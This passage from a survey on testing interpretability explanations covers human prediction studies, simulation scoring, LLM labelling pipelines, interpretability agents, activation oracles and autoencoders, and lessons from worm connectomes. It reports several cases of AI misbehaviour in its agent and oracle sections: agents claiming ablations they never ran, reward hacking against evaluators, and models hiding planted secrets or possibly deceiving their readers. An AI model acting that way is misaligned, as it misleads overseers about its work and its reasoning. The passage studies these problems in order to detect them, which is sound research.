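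Asking analysts to explain a graph aloud would probably make them less confident in their understanding, but it wouldn't show where that understanding was weak. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. After trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, participants also rated their understanding of unrelated things lower, such as how snow forms. A lower rating can therefore reflect a general loss of confidence, so researchers need questions with right answers to find the gaps.

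### Which explanations help people predict a model

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two ways to test whether a person understands an explanation of a model. In forward simulation, the person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

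Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the most influential parts of the input with a weight for each, Anchor gave a rule, and Prototype showed a similar example. A fourth showed small edits that would reverse the model's answer, and a Composite combined the other four.

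In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's answers to the same new inputs again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. The new inputs had no explanations because some methods, such as LIME, almost reveal the model's answer. The researchers also included equal numbers of right and wrong answers by the model, so students could not succeed by working out the correct answers.

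Before seeing explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and Prototype raised their accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10. No other method clearly helped when the researchers split the 2,166 responses by type of data or by type of test.

Even those two gains are tentative. Each division of the data involved ten comparisons. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one would pass by chance on average even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were also wide, mostly 8 to 12 points either way, so a real gain of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

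The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did", but their ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. The Composite was among the highest rated, averaging 5.1 on the income data, where it improved the students' accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly.

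In one example, the model classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film, simple in form" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this answer. When the researchers changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the model's answer became negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted this, and no method did better than having no explanation. Anchor's rule gave a condition under which the model would probably answer "positive", but didn't cover what would happen without it. A circuit diagram can have the same gap if it shows one route to "Austin" and leaves out another that would take over.

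The counterfactual test also works for explanations that a language model writes of its own answers. For example, a model might explain that it answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas. This implies that the model will give the same answer for Houston, so researchers can ask about ten other Texan cities and count how often the prediction holds. If it holds for nine of them, the explanation predicts the model's answers well, but the model still may not have used the state as an intermediate step.

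### Predicting what part of a model responds to

Researchers have run larger tests on image models, where people can quickly judge the inputs that most strongly activate a unit, one of the model's internal pattern detectors. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new photographs would do the same. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time when the examples were ordinary photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, compared with 50% for guessing.

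In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. The number of examples mattered more. Accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images when people saw one picture instead of nine.

Predicting the effect of an intervention was much harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. They asked 323 people recruited online which version would activate the unit more strongly. Each participant saw one type of example images, or none. People were right 60% of the time with no examples, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs.

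Examples improved accuracy by about 7 points in this experiment, compared with about 40 in the earlier one, where people without examples did little better than chance. The two experiments used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that knowing what activates a unit isn't enough to predict reliably what would happen if part of the input changed. Analysts label features mainly from text that activates them, then use the labels to predict the effects of interventions.

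Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine models. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images while others were trained on about one million. Neither more parameters nor more training data made the units easier to predict. People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and they scored no higher on any newer model than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

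The 80% accuracy came from an easy version of the task, in which one photograph activated the unit about as strongly as any in the collection and the other about as weakly as any. For two of the models, the researchers also used photographs that produced slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. Units that were easy to predict in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one. In these models at least, examples of a unit's strongest activations were much less useful for predicting its weaker ones.

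Later work has moved from a model's own units to learned features like those in attribution graphs. Participants in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) saw examples of a feature from one of six vision models, then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described it in words. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gave 21 people a fuller task. They looked at five images, named what a feature responded to, and then predicted its activity in 16 places on each of ten more images. The task took 25 minutes on average, even though the researchers simplified the scale to low, medium and high and used only two features, bare branches and water. At that rate, testing a reader on each of the 26 nodes selected for the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B would take more than five hours, not counting questions about how the nodes connect.

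Some recent tests still ask for opinions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. This is quick, but Hase and Bansal's results are a reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of understanding. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a better test, which evaluated MACO, a new method for generating synthetic images. Among 174 people, those who saw MACO's images were more likely to pick the photograph that a unit preferred than those who saw images from an older method.

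### Simulation scoring

Human tests are too expensive to run on every feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would cost more than $100 million.

Simulation scoring, the method ADAG used for its labels, replaces the human reader with a language model. Arora and colleagues credit Bills and colleagues with introducing it in 2023. For a single feature, the simulator model predicts from the label how active the feature is at each token of some new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted activities $p_i$ and the actual ones $a_i$:

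$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages. Suppose a feature has activities of 4, 0, 0 and 8 on the words "Dallas", "is", "in" and "Texas". Two labels might lead to these predictions:

| Label | "Dallas" | "is" | "in" | "Texas" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Texas" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.87 |
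| Texas and its cities | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |

The better label gets a perfect score even though its predictions are a quarter too high, because correlation does not depend on scale. This error can matter in a circuit, where a later feature may become active at 10 but not at 8.

A high score shows that the label contains enough information for the simulator to predict the feature on the test passages. A person might do worse, because they may not recognise an obscure name that the simulator can use, and they may lose concentration over thousands of passages. A low score doesn't prove that a person would fail, because the simulator may predict poorly from a label that people find clear.

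*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the possibility that features behave abnormally in ways that never appear in machine-written labels. If the test passages also omit these cases, a label can score well without covering them.

Researchers could check the simulator by giving people a sample of its tasks. If the labels that work for the simulator also work for people, the simulator can reasonably replace human readers in testing similar labels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* gave its participants nearly the same task as its automated method, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released their human responses so that others could develop automated measures that match them.

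Even a well-checked simulator tests only one label at a time. Patel and colleagues concluded from automated metrics that machine-made supernodes are as interpretable as human-made ones. That supports using machine-made supernodes, but it does not establish whether a person could combine the six or seven supernodes in a graph to predict the model's answer.

### A test for attribution graphs

No published study appears to have given people attribution graphs and then measured how well they could predict the model's behavior. Such a study could borrow most of its design from existing studies of simpler explanations.

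The researchers would start with 16 prompts, chosen at random. If they used only prompts with satisfying graphs, they would measure the method at its best. For each prompt, an analyst who won't see the test questions prepares a supernode diagram and a text summary. Every reader sees the prompt, the model's five likeliest next tokens and its answers to ten related prompts. What else they see depends on the condition:

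| Condition | Additional material |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Raw graph | The graph after default pruning, in the usual interface, with text examples for each feature but no labels or groups |
| Supernode diagram | Up to ten labelled supernodes and the edges between them |
| Text summary | The same mechanism in 150 words |

After training on the interface, thirty-two readers each read four different prompts, one in each condition. The researchers rotate the prompts so that two people read each prompt in each condition. This design keeps an easy prompt or an unusually able reader from favouring one kind of explanation.

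A reader has one hour per prompt, including the time to answer 24 questions. The material stays on the screen, because some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned once it was gone. All the questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. They come in equal numbers from three groups:

1. New inputs. The reader sees an edited prompt and chooses which of two tokens the model finds more likely. The model is wrong in half the cases, so general knowledge isn't enough.
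2. Interventions. The reader sees a list of features, with text examples for each, and predicts whether suppressing them changes the model's top answer. It does in half the cases.
3. Failures. The reader sees two similar prompts and picks the one that the model gets wrong.

The correct answers come from running the original model. If the researchers took them from the graph, a reader could get full marks for understanding an explanation that was wrong.

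The basic score is the difference in accuracy between each explanation and no explanation, reported separately for each group of questions. For interventions, the researchers can also calculate how much of the available information readers managed to use. They run the same interventions in the local replacement model, which is what the graph describes, and count how often it correctly predicts the original. If readers are right at a rate of $R$ with the explanation and $R_0$ without it, and the replacement model is right at a rate of $G$, the share is

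$$u = \frac{R - R_0}{G - R_0}$$

With $R = 70\%$, $R_0 = 60\%$ and $G = 80\%$, readers have gained half of what they could have gained from the graph. If $G$ were only 62%, better readers or more time would make little difference, because the most they could gain would be two percentage points. The calculation helps distinguish a graph that people can't follow from one that isn't faithful.

Thirty-two readers should be enough to detect a fairly large effect. With 24 two-choice questions per condition and accuracy around 65%, chance alone gives each reader's score difference between two conditions a standard deviation of about 14 points. If real differences between readers and prompts add another 10, the total is about 17 (the square root of the sum of the squares). About 30 readers would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 points, allowing for three comparisons with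 the no-explanation condition. Drawing separate conclusions about each group of eight questions would require more readers.

Readers would also state how confident they are in each answer, from 50% to 100%. Someone who averages 85% confidence but is right 65% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. If the diagram raised confidence much more than accuracy, it would make readers feel they understood the circuit without making them much better at answering questions about it. The text summary could do the same. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust its source, and names AI as one such source.

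Two variations would test directly whether comprehension is the limit. In the first, researchers give readers diagrams with 5, 10, 20 or 40 nodes. Larger diagrams contain more of the computation, so accuracy should rise with size until readers can no longer use the extra detail. In the second, researchers give readers 20 minutes, one hour or two hours. If accuracy is still rising at two hours, reading is slow but people haven't reached a limit. If accuracy levels off well below the replacement model's, more time alone won't help.

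### Timing how long it takes to find the answer

This test gives readers a finished explanation, but an analyst has to find one. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey suggest timing how long people take to get from first seeing a new behaviour to a correct, validated hypothesis about its cause, and comparing tools by how much they shorten that time. This measurement would replace the informal estimate of one to two hours per graph, which leaves out validation. It would also show whether attribution graphs are faster than simpler methods, such as trying many prompts and watching how the model responds.

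It is hard to judge whether a reader's hypothesis is correct, because nobody knows the true mechanism behind most behaviours of a large model. Researchers would have to plant a mechanism, as they do in auditing games, or choose a set of interventions whose effects a correct hypothesis must predict. They would also have to decide in advance how precise the hypothesis must be. A reader could take minutes to find and confirm that the model works out the state first, but much longer to explain the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and how much it contributes.

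Average times can be misleading because some analysts will never find the answer. Suppose nine out of ten people find it with one tool, in an average of 90 minutes, and three out of ten find it with another, in an average of 30. The second tool looks three times as fast, but most of its users failed. A better comparison is the share of analysts who have the correct hypothesis after 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and so on. Those who settle on a wrong hypothesis would count as failures however quickly they finished. Researchers should report them separately from those who ran out of time, since only the first group would have gone on to act on a mistake.

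## Language models as readers of circuits

A language model can take over four of the analyst's jobs: labelling features, grouping them, choosing which graphs a person should look at, and running the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Some of these jobs require more trust in the model than others. An analyst can correct a wrong label by looking at one feature, but if the model never passes on a graph, nobody will notice a mechanism in it.

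### Sorting features by their descriptions

ADAG and probe prompting measure how features behave and group them by fixed rules. Patel and colleagues tried something simpler, which was to show a language model a list of feature descriptions and ask it to sort them. GPT-5 mini did all the work. For each feature in a pruned graph of Gemma-2-2B, it read five passages that activate the feature, along with the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and wrote a description of up to 35 words. It then formed supernodes in three phases:

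1. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposed named groups, and left out any feature that seemed irrelevant.
2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group or leaving it out. It could create new groups but was told to do so rarely.
3. It reviewed the result, dropping irrelevant groups, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

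In all three phases, GPT-5 mini's input also included the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. This context helps it group features by what matters for the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, it can merge the neighbouring states into one group and keep Texas separate. But a labeller given the answer "Austin" may be too quick to interpret features as being about Texas, just as a person would be. The instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring group names to come from the feature descriptions, not the prompt.

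A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05 to annotate, and one of about 585 features costs about $0.60. Annotating 1,000 graphs of the larger size would cost only about $600.

To compare these supernodes with human-made ones, the researchers used the 15 graphs that people had annotated for the *circuit-tracer* library. A language model judged the supernodes in two tests. In feature detection, it read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In text detection, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

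| Who grouped the features | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

People and the pipeline did about equally well on text detection. The pipeline's lead on feature detection is probably inflated, because the nine wrong options came from features that whoever did the grouping had left out. People grouped only 34 features per graph on average, so they must have left out many that would have fitted one of their groups. The full pipeline grouped about 208, which left fewer plausible wrong options. The pipeline also sorted features by the same descriptions that the judge later read, while people could use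 other evidence. Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave broadly similar results.

A more demanding test used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97. It missed relevant features in two of the other three graphs, and the third contained none. Switching these supernodes off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, even on questions Gemma had got wrong. The doubling is better evidence because suppression is a weak test.

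The pipeline worked less well on Gemma's raw neurons. On the same questions, it placed only 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder features, and it missed Vermont on the question about the state containing Burlington. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. A neuron can also have a clear function that is irrelevant to the question, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in another model have one main function.

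### Coherent groups that explain nothing

The pipeline had a more serious weakness on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. The pipeline's supernodes had names such as "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model sorted all 1,885 names and found that 65% referred to tokens in the problem, 29% referred to numbers the model under study might output, and only 12 names referred to any arithmetic mechanism.

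On 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A group of features that respond to the digit 4 is coherent, so a judge can easily tell what belongs in it, but the group doesn't explain how the model adds. Such high scores are therefore weak evidence that a machine has understood a circuit.

Some of the failure may be due to the graphs. Gemma might add differently from Haiku, or the transcoders used on Gemma might lack the right features. But the pipeline would probably have missed the mechanism anyway, because GPT-5 mini didn't have the addition plots that helped researchers label such features correctly.

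The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position. It sorts the parts of a circuit without using the edges between them, so a person still has to trace the paths between the supernodes.

### Choosing which graphs to read

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to screen 1,000 Wikipedia graphs for interesting ones. It read each graph's supernodes and gave scores from 1 to 10 for hidden intermediate steps, competing computations, abstract concepts, unexpected mechanisms and anything else worth noticing. People reviewed ten of the graphs, and the researchers presented the one about the river and one for the text "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best". Gemma continued this text with "Animated", but the graph had separate supernodes for several award categories, so the model seemed to be promoting several possible answers in parallel.

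Two good leads in ten graphs is a useful result for a search that took so little human time. However, the screening instructions illustrate most of the qualities with findings that Lindsey and colleagues had already published, such as the Texas step in the Dallas example. Such a search is likely to find more examples of known mechanisms and may overlook new types.

People could estimate how much the screening misses by reading a random sample of the rejected graphs. Suppose they read 50 and find nothing interesting. If 6% of the rejected graphs were interesting, the chance of this would be

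$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$$

so they could be about 95% confident that the true share is below 6%. That would still allow for as many as 59 interesting graphs among the 990, and reading the sample would take 50 to 100 hours. Sampling can show that a screener is reasonably good, but it can't rule out a rare mechanism.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can also form, test and revise hypotheses, which Patel and colleagues left to people. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave it the parts of six circuits that people had already studied and asked it what each part does. One of these circuits completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the parts were attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information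 between positions.

In each round, the agent reviewed its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could look at what a head attended to, replace a part's activity with activity from another prompt, and write its own prompts. It once changed the sentence so that both people acted, to see how the ambiguity affected the head. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 experiments or other tool calls per part. Claude then grouped the parts by their descriptions.

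A second language model compared the results with the published explanations, and the agent did fairly well. But a simpler system, which gave Claude one fixed set of results and asked for an immediate answer, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust this kind of comparison:

- The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new passages the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.
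- The agent may remember the answer. Asked directly, Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and say what each one did. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology.
- The agent may guess. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could describe a similar algorithm without running any experiments.
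- A comparison of final answers gives no credit for good experiments.

To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence, though memory may have helped when the evidence was only partly scrambled. Newer models will probably design better experiments, but they will also have been trained on more of the published answers.

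Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the size of the change measures how different the heads are. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance from the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

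A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6, and a negative score suggests that a head belongs in another group. Across five of the circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent's results varied widely between runs, and its best run scored higher than the published groups on three circuits. Researchers could use the score to pick the best of several runs. But the score only measures whether heads belong together, so an agent could still wrongly describe heads that it had grouped correctly.

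Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, check research by rerunning its code. Their system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether a project's conclusions follow from its results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new models or data. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had an inconsistency or similar flaw. In one project, an agent had tested only a subset of the examples, so it reported a correlation of 0.66 where the rerun gave 0.72.

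The full system agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, while versions that couldn't see or run the code agreed only about 45% of the time. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, describes agents that claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their importance. The agents' code showed that they hadn't, but someone who read only the report would have believed them.

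Agents can also learn to satisfy the evaluator instead of doing the task. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used language models to score how interpretable other models were, found reward hacking in its experiments. It adds that a high score from a language model may not mean that people would find the result interpretable.

### Turning activity into words

Some tools skip the graph and translate a model's internal activity directly into language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's residual stream. The question contains placeholder tokens. Early in the copy's processing, the software takes the vector $h$ at a placeholder and adds a vector $v$ from the original model, rescaled to the same length:

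$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The copy can then answer questions such as whether the original was reading a positive review. It learns this from about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the activity. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

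Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracle's answers on models with planted secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the earlier tool 52%. The oracle was still wrong about the secret word most of the time, and its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones.

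The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the options reversed, in case the oracle tended to pick whichever came last. Even a correct answer may reveal little about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may use the model's activity to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text, which a person could have read directly.

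Natural language autoencoders have a check built into their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average vector, the score is

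$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions contained a lot of information about the vectors.

The explanations also contained many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the system named a specific source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. These checks apply to claims about the text, but there is usually nothing to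 compare claims about the model's reasoning with. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tests systems that start from plausible or deliberately implausible guesses, and avoids calling any of them "true" because nobody knows the underlying computation.

One way to test a description is to edit it. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, but the result showed that the description contained information the model used.

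Attribution graphs provided another check. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then looked for evidence of this in a graph and found features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model processed the question. The model attended to this earlier answer more strongly than to the tool's result. Because the researchers knew from the descriptions what to look for, they could use the graph to test one idea without understanding all of it.

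The Jacobian lens translates activity into single words without training a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced it in July 2026, describes how to calculate the average effect of a small change at one layer on the model's final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a new vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words the vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

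When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" was prominent in the list just before the model named it. They then replaced the part of the activity associated with "Soccer" with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test across 14 categories, these swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues alongside the work, in which Neel Nanda reports reproducing some of the findings on an open model.

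The lens covers only a small part of what a model does. It works best for concepts that fit in one token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the activity it captures accounts for at most 10% of the total variation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) made it more reliable, mainly by discarding groups of activity that gave poor readings. Even a perfect list of words would not show how the model got from one to the next. For example, the list could contain "Texas" without showing whether the model used Texas to reach "Austin" or took the shortcut.

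### Checking a machine's reading

The fourth premise is that having machines read circuits does not give people an understanding they can check. Machines can save people the effort of reading, but people then have to decide whether to believe the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when something is wrong. For example, a doctor should be able to tell from the explanation that a medical model has made a mistake. By that standard, a fluent summary can be worse than a list of raw numbers, because it gives the reader no reason to be suspicious.

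Checking a model's reading of a graph by hand can take as long as reading the graph without the model. Bai and colleagues' human experts spent 2.2 hours on each project, slightly longer than the usual estimate for reading one graph. A second model could check the first instead, but this works only if the two make different mistakes.

Bai and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what two checkers can miss together. The human experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, or 118 in total. If all of these problems were real and the two missed problems independently, the standard estimate of the true total is

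$$\frac{87 \times 118}{67} \approx 153$$

Together they found 138, which leaves about 15 that both missed. If the same problems tend to be hard for both, they missed more than that. Two language models with similar training probably miss more of the same problems than a person and a model do. Patel and colleagues' three judges came from different companies, but they all read descriptions written by GPT-5 mini, so none of them could recover what those descriptions left out.

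A machine reader may also be unreliable in ways that matter for safety. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle answers that a model isn't thinking about deception, the concept may be absent or the oracle may be unable to report it. A capable reader might also mislead people on purpose. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, favour having a model explain itself in conversation, but consider this less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive.

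Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one form of hidden communication, a private code in the describing model's descriptions. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The main reply to these worries is that people can check an explanation's predictions without reading the graph or trusting the explanation's author. For example, anyone with access to the model can test the claim that replacing the Texas features with California ones will change "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Prospects for Alignment Automation* similarly argues for delegating interpretability research, on the grounds that software can verify progress automatically. It accepts that this may help only with safety problems that have well-specified goals.

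For such a check to work against a dishonest reader, people should choose the tests after the reader has committed to an explanation. Suppose a false explanation makes the wrong prediction on a fraction $q$ of possible tests. The chance of catching it with $n$ random tests is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 10%, 30 tests will catch it 96% of the time. If $q$ is one in 1,000, 30 tests will catch it only 3% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time takes about 3,000 tests. Computers can run that many, as Birardi and Paulo's 44,596 swaps show. But the calculation assumes that the tests include the rare cases, and people may not know what those cases are.

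Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The arithmetic supernodes would pass many tests, because features labelled "digit 4" do respond to the digit 4. To find what is missing, people have to check how much of the model's behaviour the explanation predicts, as well as whether its statements are true. A summary of just "digit 4" and "plus sign" wouldn't help anyone predict how suppressing a feature would change the sum.

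People can check many of a language model's specific claims about a circuit, often with much less work than reading the graph themselves. When a model does the reading, the main difficulty becomes deciding which tests to run, which is easiest when the explanation makes a definite prediction. A report that a graph contains nothing dangerous makes no such prediction. Researchers can test the same reader by hiding secrets in other models and counting how many it finds, but the result applies only to the kinds of secret they thought to plant.

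## Wiring diagrams without understanding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were trying to read complete circuit diagrams decades before anyone drew one for a language model. These diagrams, called connectomes, map an animal's neurons and the synapses that carry signals between them. Neuroscientists' experience with them helps answer whether a full description of parts and connections amounts to understanding.

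### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, pieced together from electron-microscope images of thin slices. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained in the worm's nerve cord, but no other animal had a map nearly as complete.

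Researchers used the diagram to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, then watched how the worm's behaviour changed. By 2013, they had found a role for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types. But Bargmann and Marder (2013) point out in *From the connectome to brain function* that researchers still did not know what most of the connections did.

A worm touched on the tail speeds up. The sensory neurons responsible make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential to the response. The sensory neurons connect to that class through just two chemical synapses and two direct electrical links. For a touch on the head, the key link consists of 2 synapses out of 58. Simplifying the diagram by keeping the connections with the most synapses would probably have deleted the ones that mattered. Attribution graphs are less prone to this mistake because their edges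 measure contributions on a particular prompt instead of counting synapses.

### What the diagram leaves out

The worm's diagram shows which neurons connect, but often not whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. It also omits the neurons' electrical properties. In one experiment, researchers used a computer to link two neurons from a crab so that each inhibited the other, and the pair fired in alternation. Changing either the strength of the link or a single current within one of the neurons greatly altered the rhythm. The wiring alone therefore isn't enough to predict how even two neurons will behave.

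Neuromodulators add a further difficulty because these chemicals, which include serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, can drift well beyond the synapse and change how neurons respond for seconds or hours. In the crab's stomach circuit, which has about 27 neurons, they affect every neuron and every synapse. Some synapses have no effect until a modulator strengthens them.

The same wiring can support opposite behaviours. One type of sensory neuron in the worm detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the source, while its electrical links make the worm more likely to join others. The diagram shows both routes, but which one prevails depends on the worm's condition.

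A machine reading the diagram would fail for the same reasons, so these failures are not evidence of a limit on human comprehension. But Bargmann and Marder expected such a limit in larger circuits. They thought collecting the data would be easier than finding "new methods that allow our human brains to understand what we find", because people are bad at following several nonlinear processes at once.

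### Signals measured neuron by neuron

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the worm's wiring diagram directly. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time and recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. Only 6% passed a strict test for whether a signal reliably travelled from one neuron to the other. Many pairs with a direct connection reliably showed no response.

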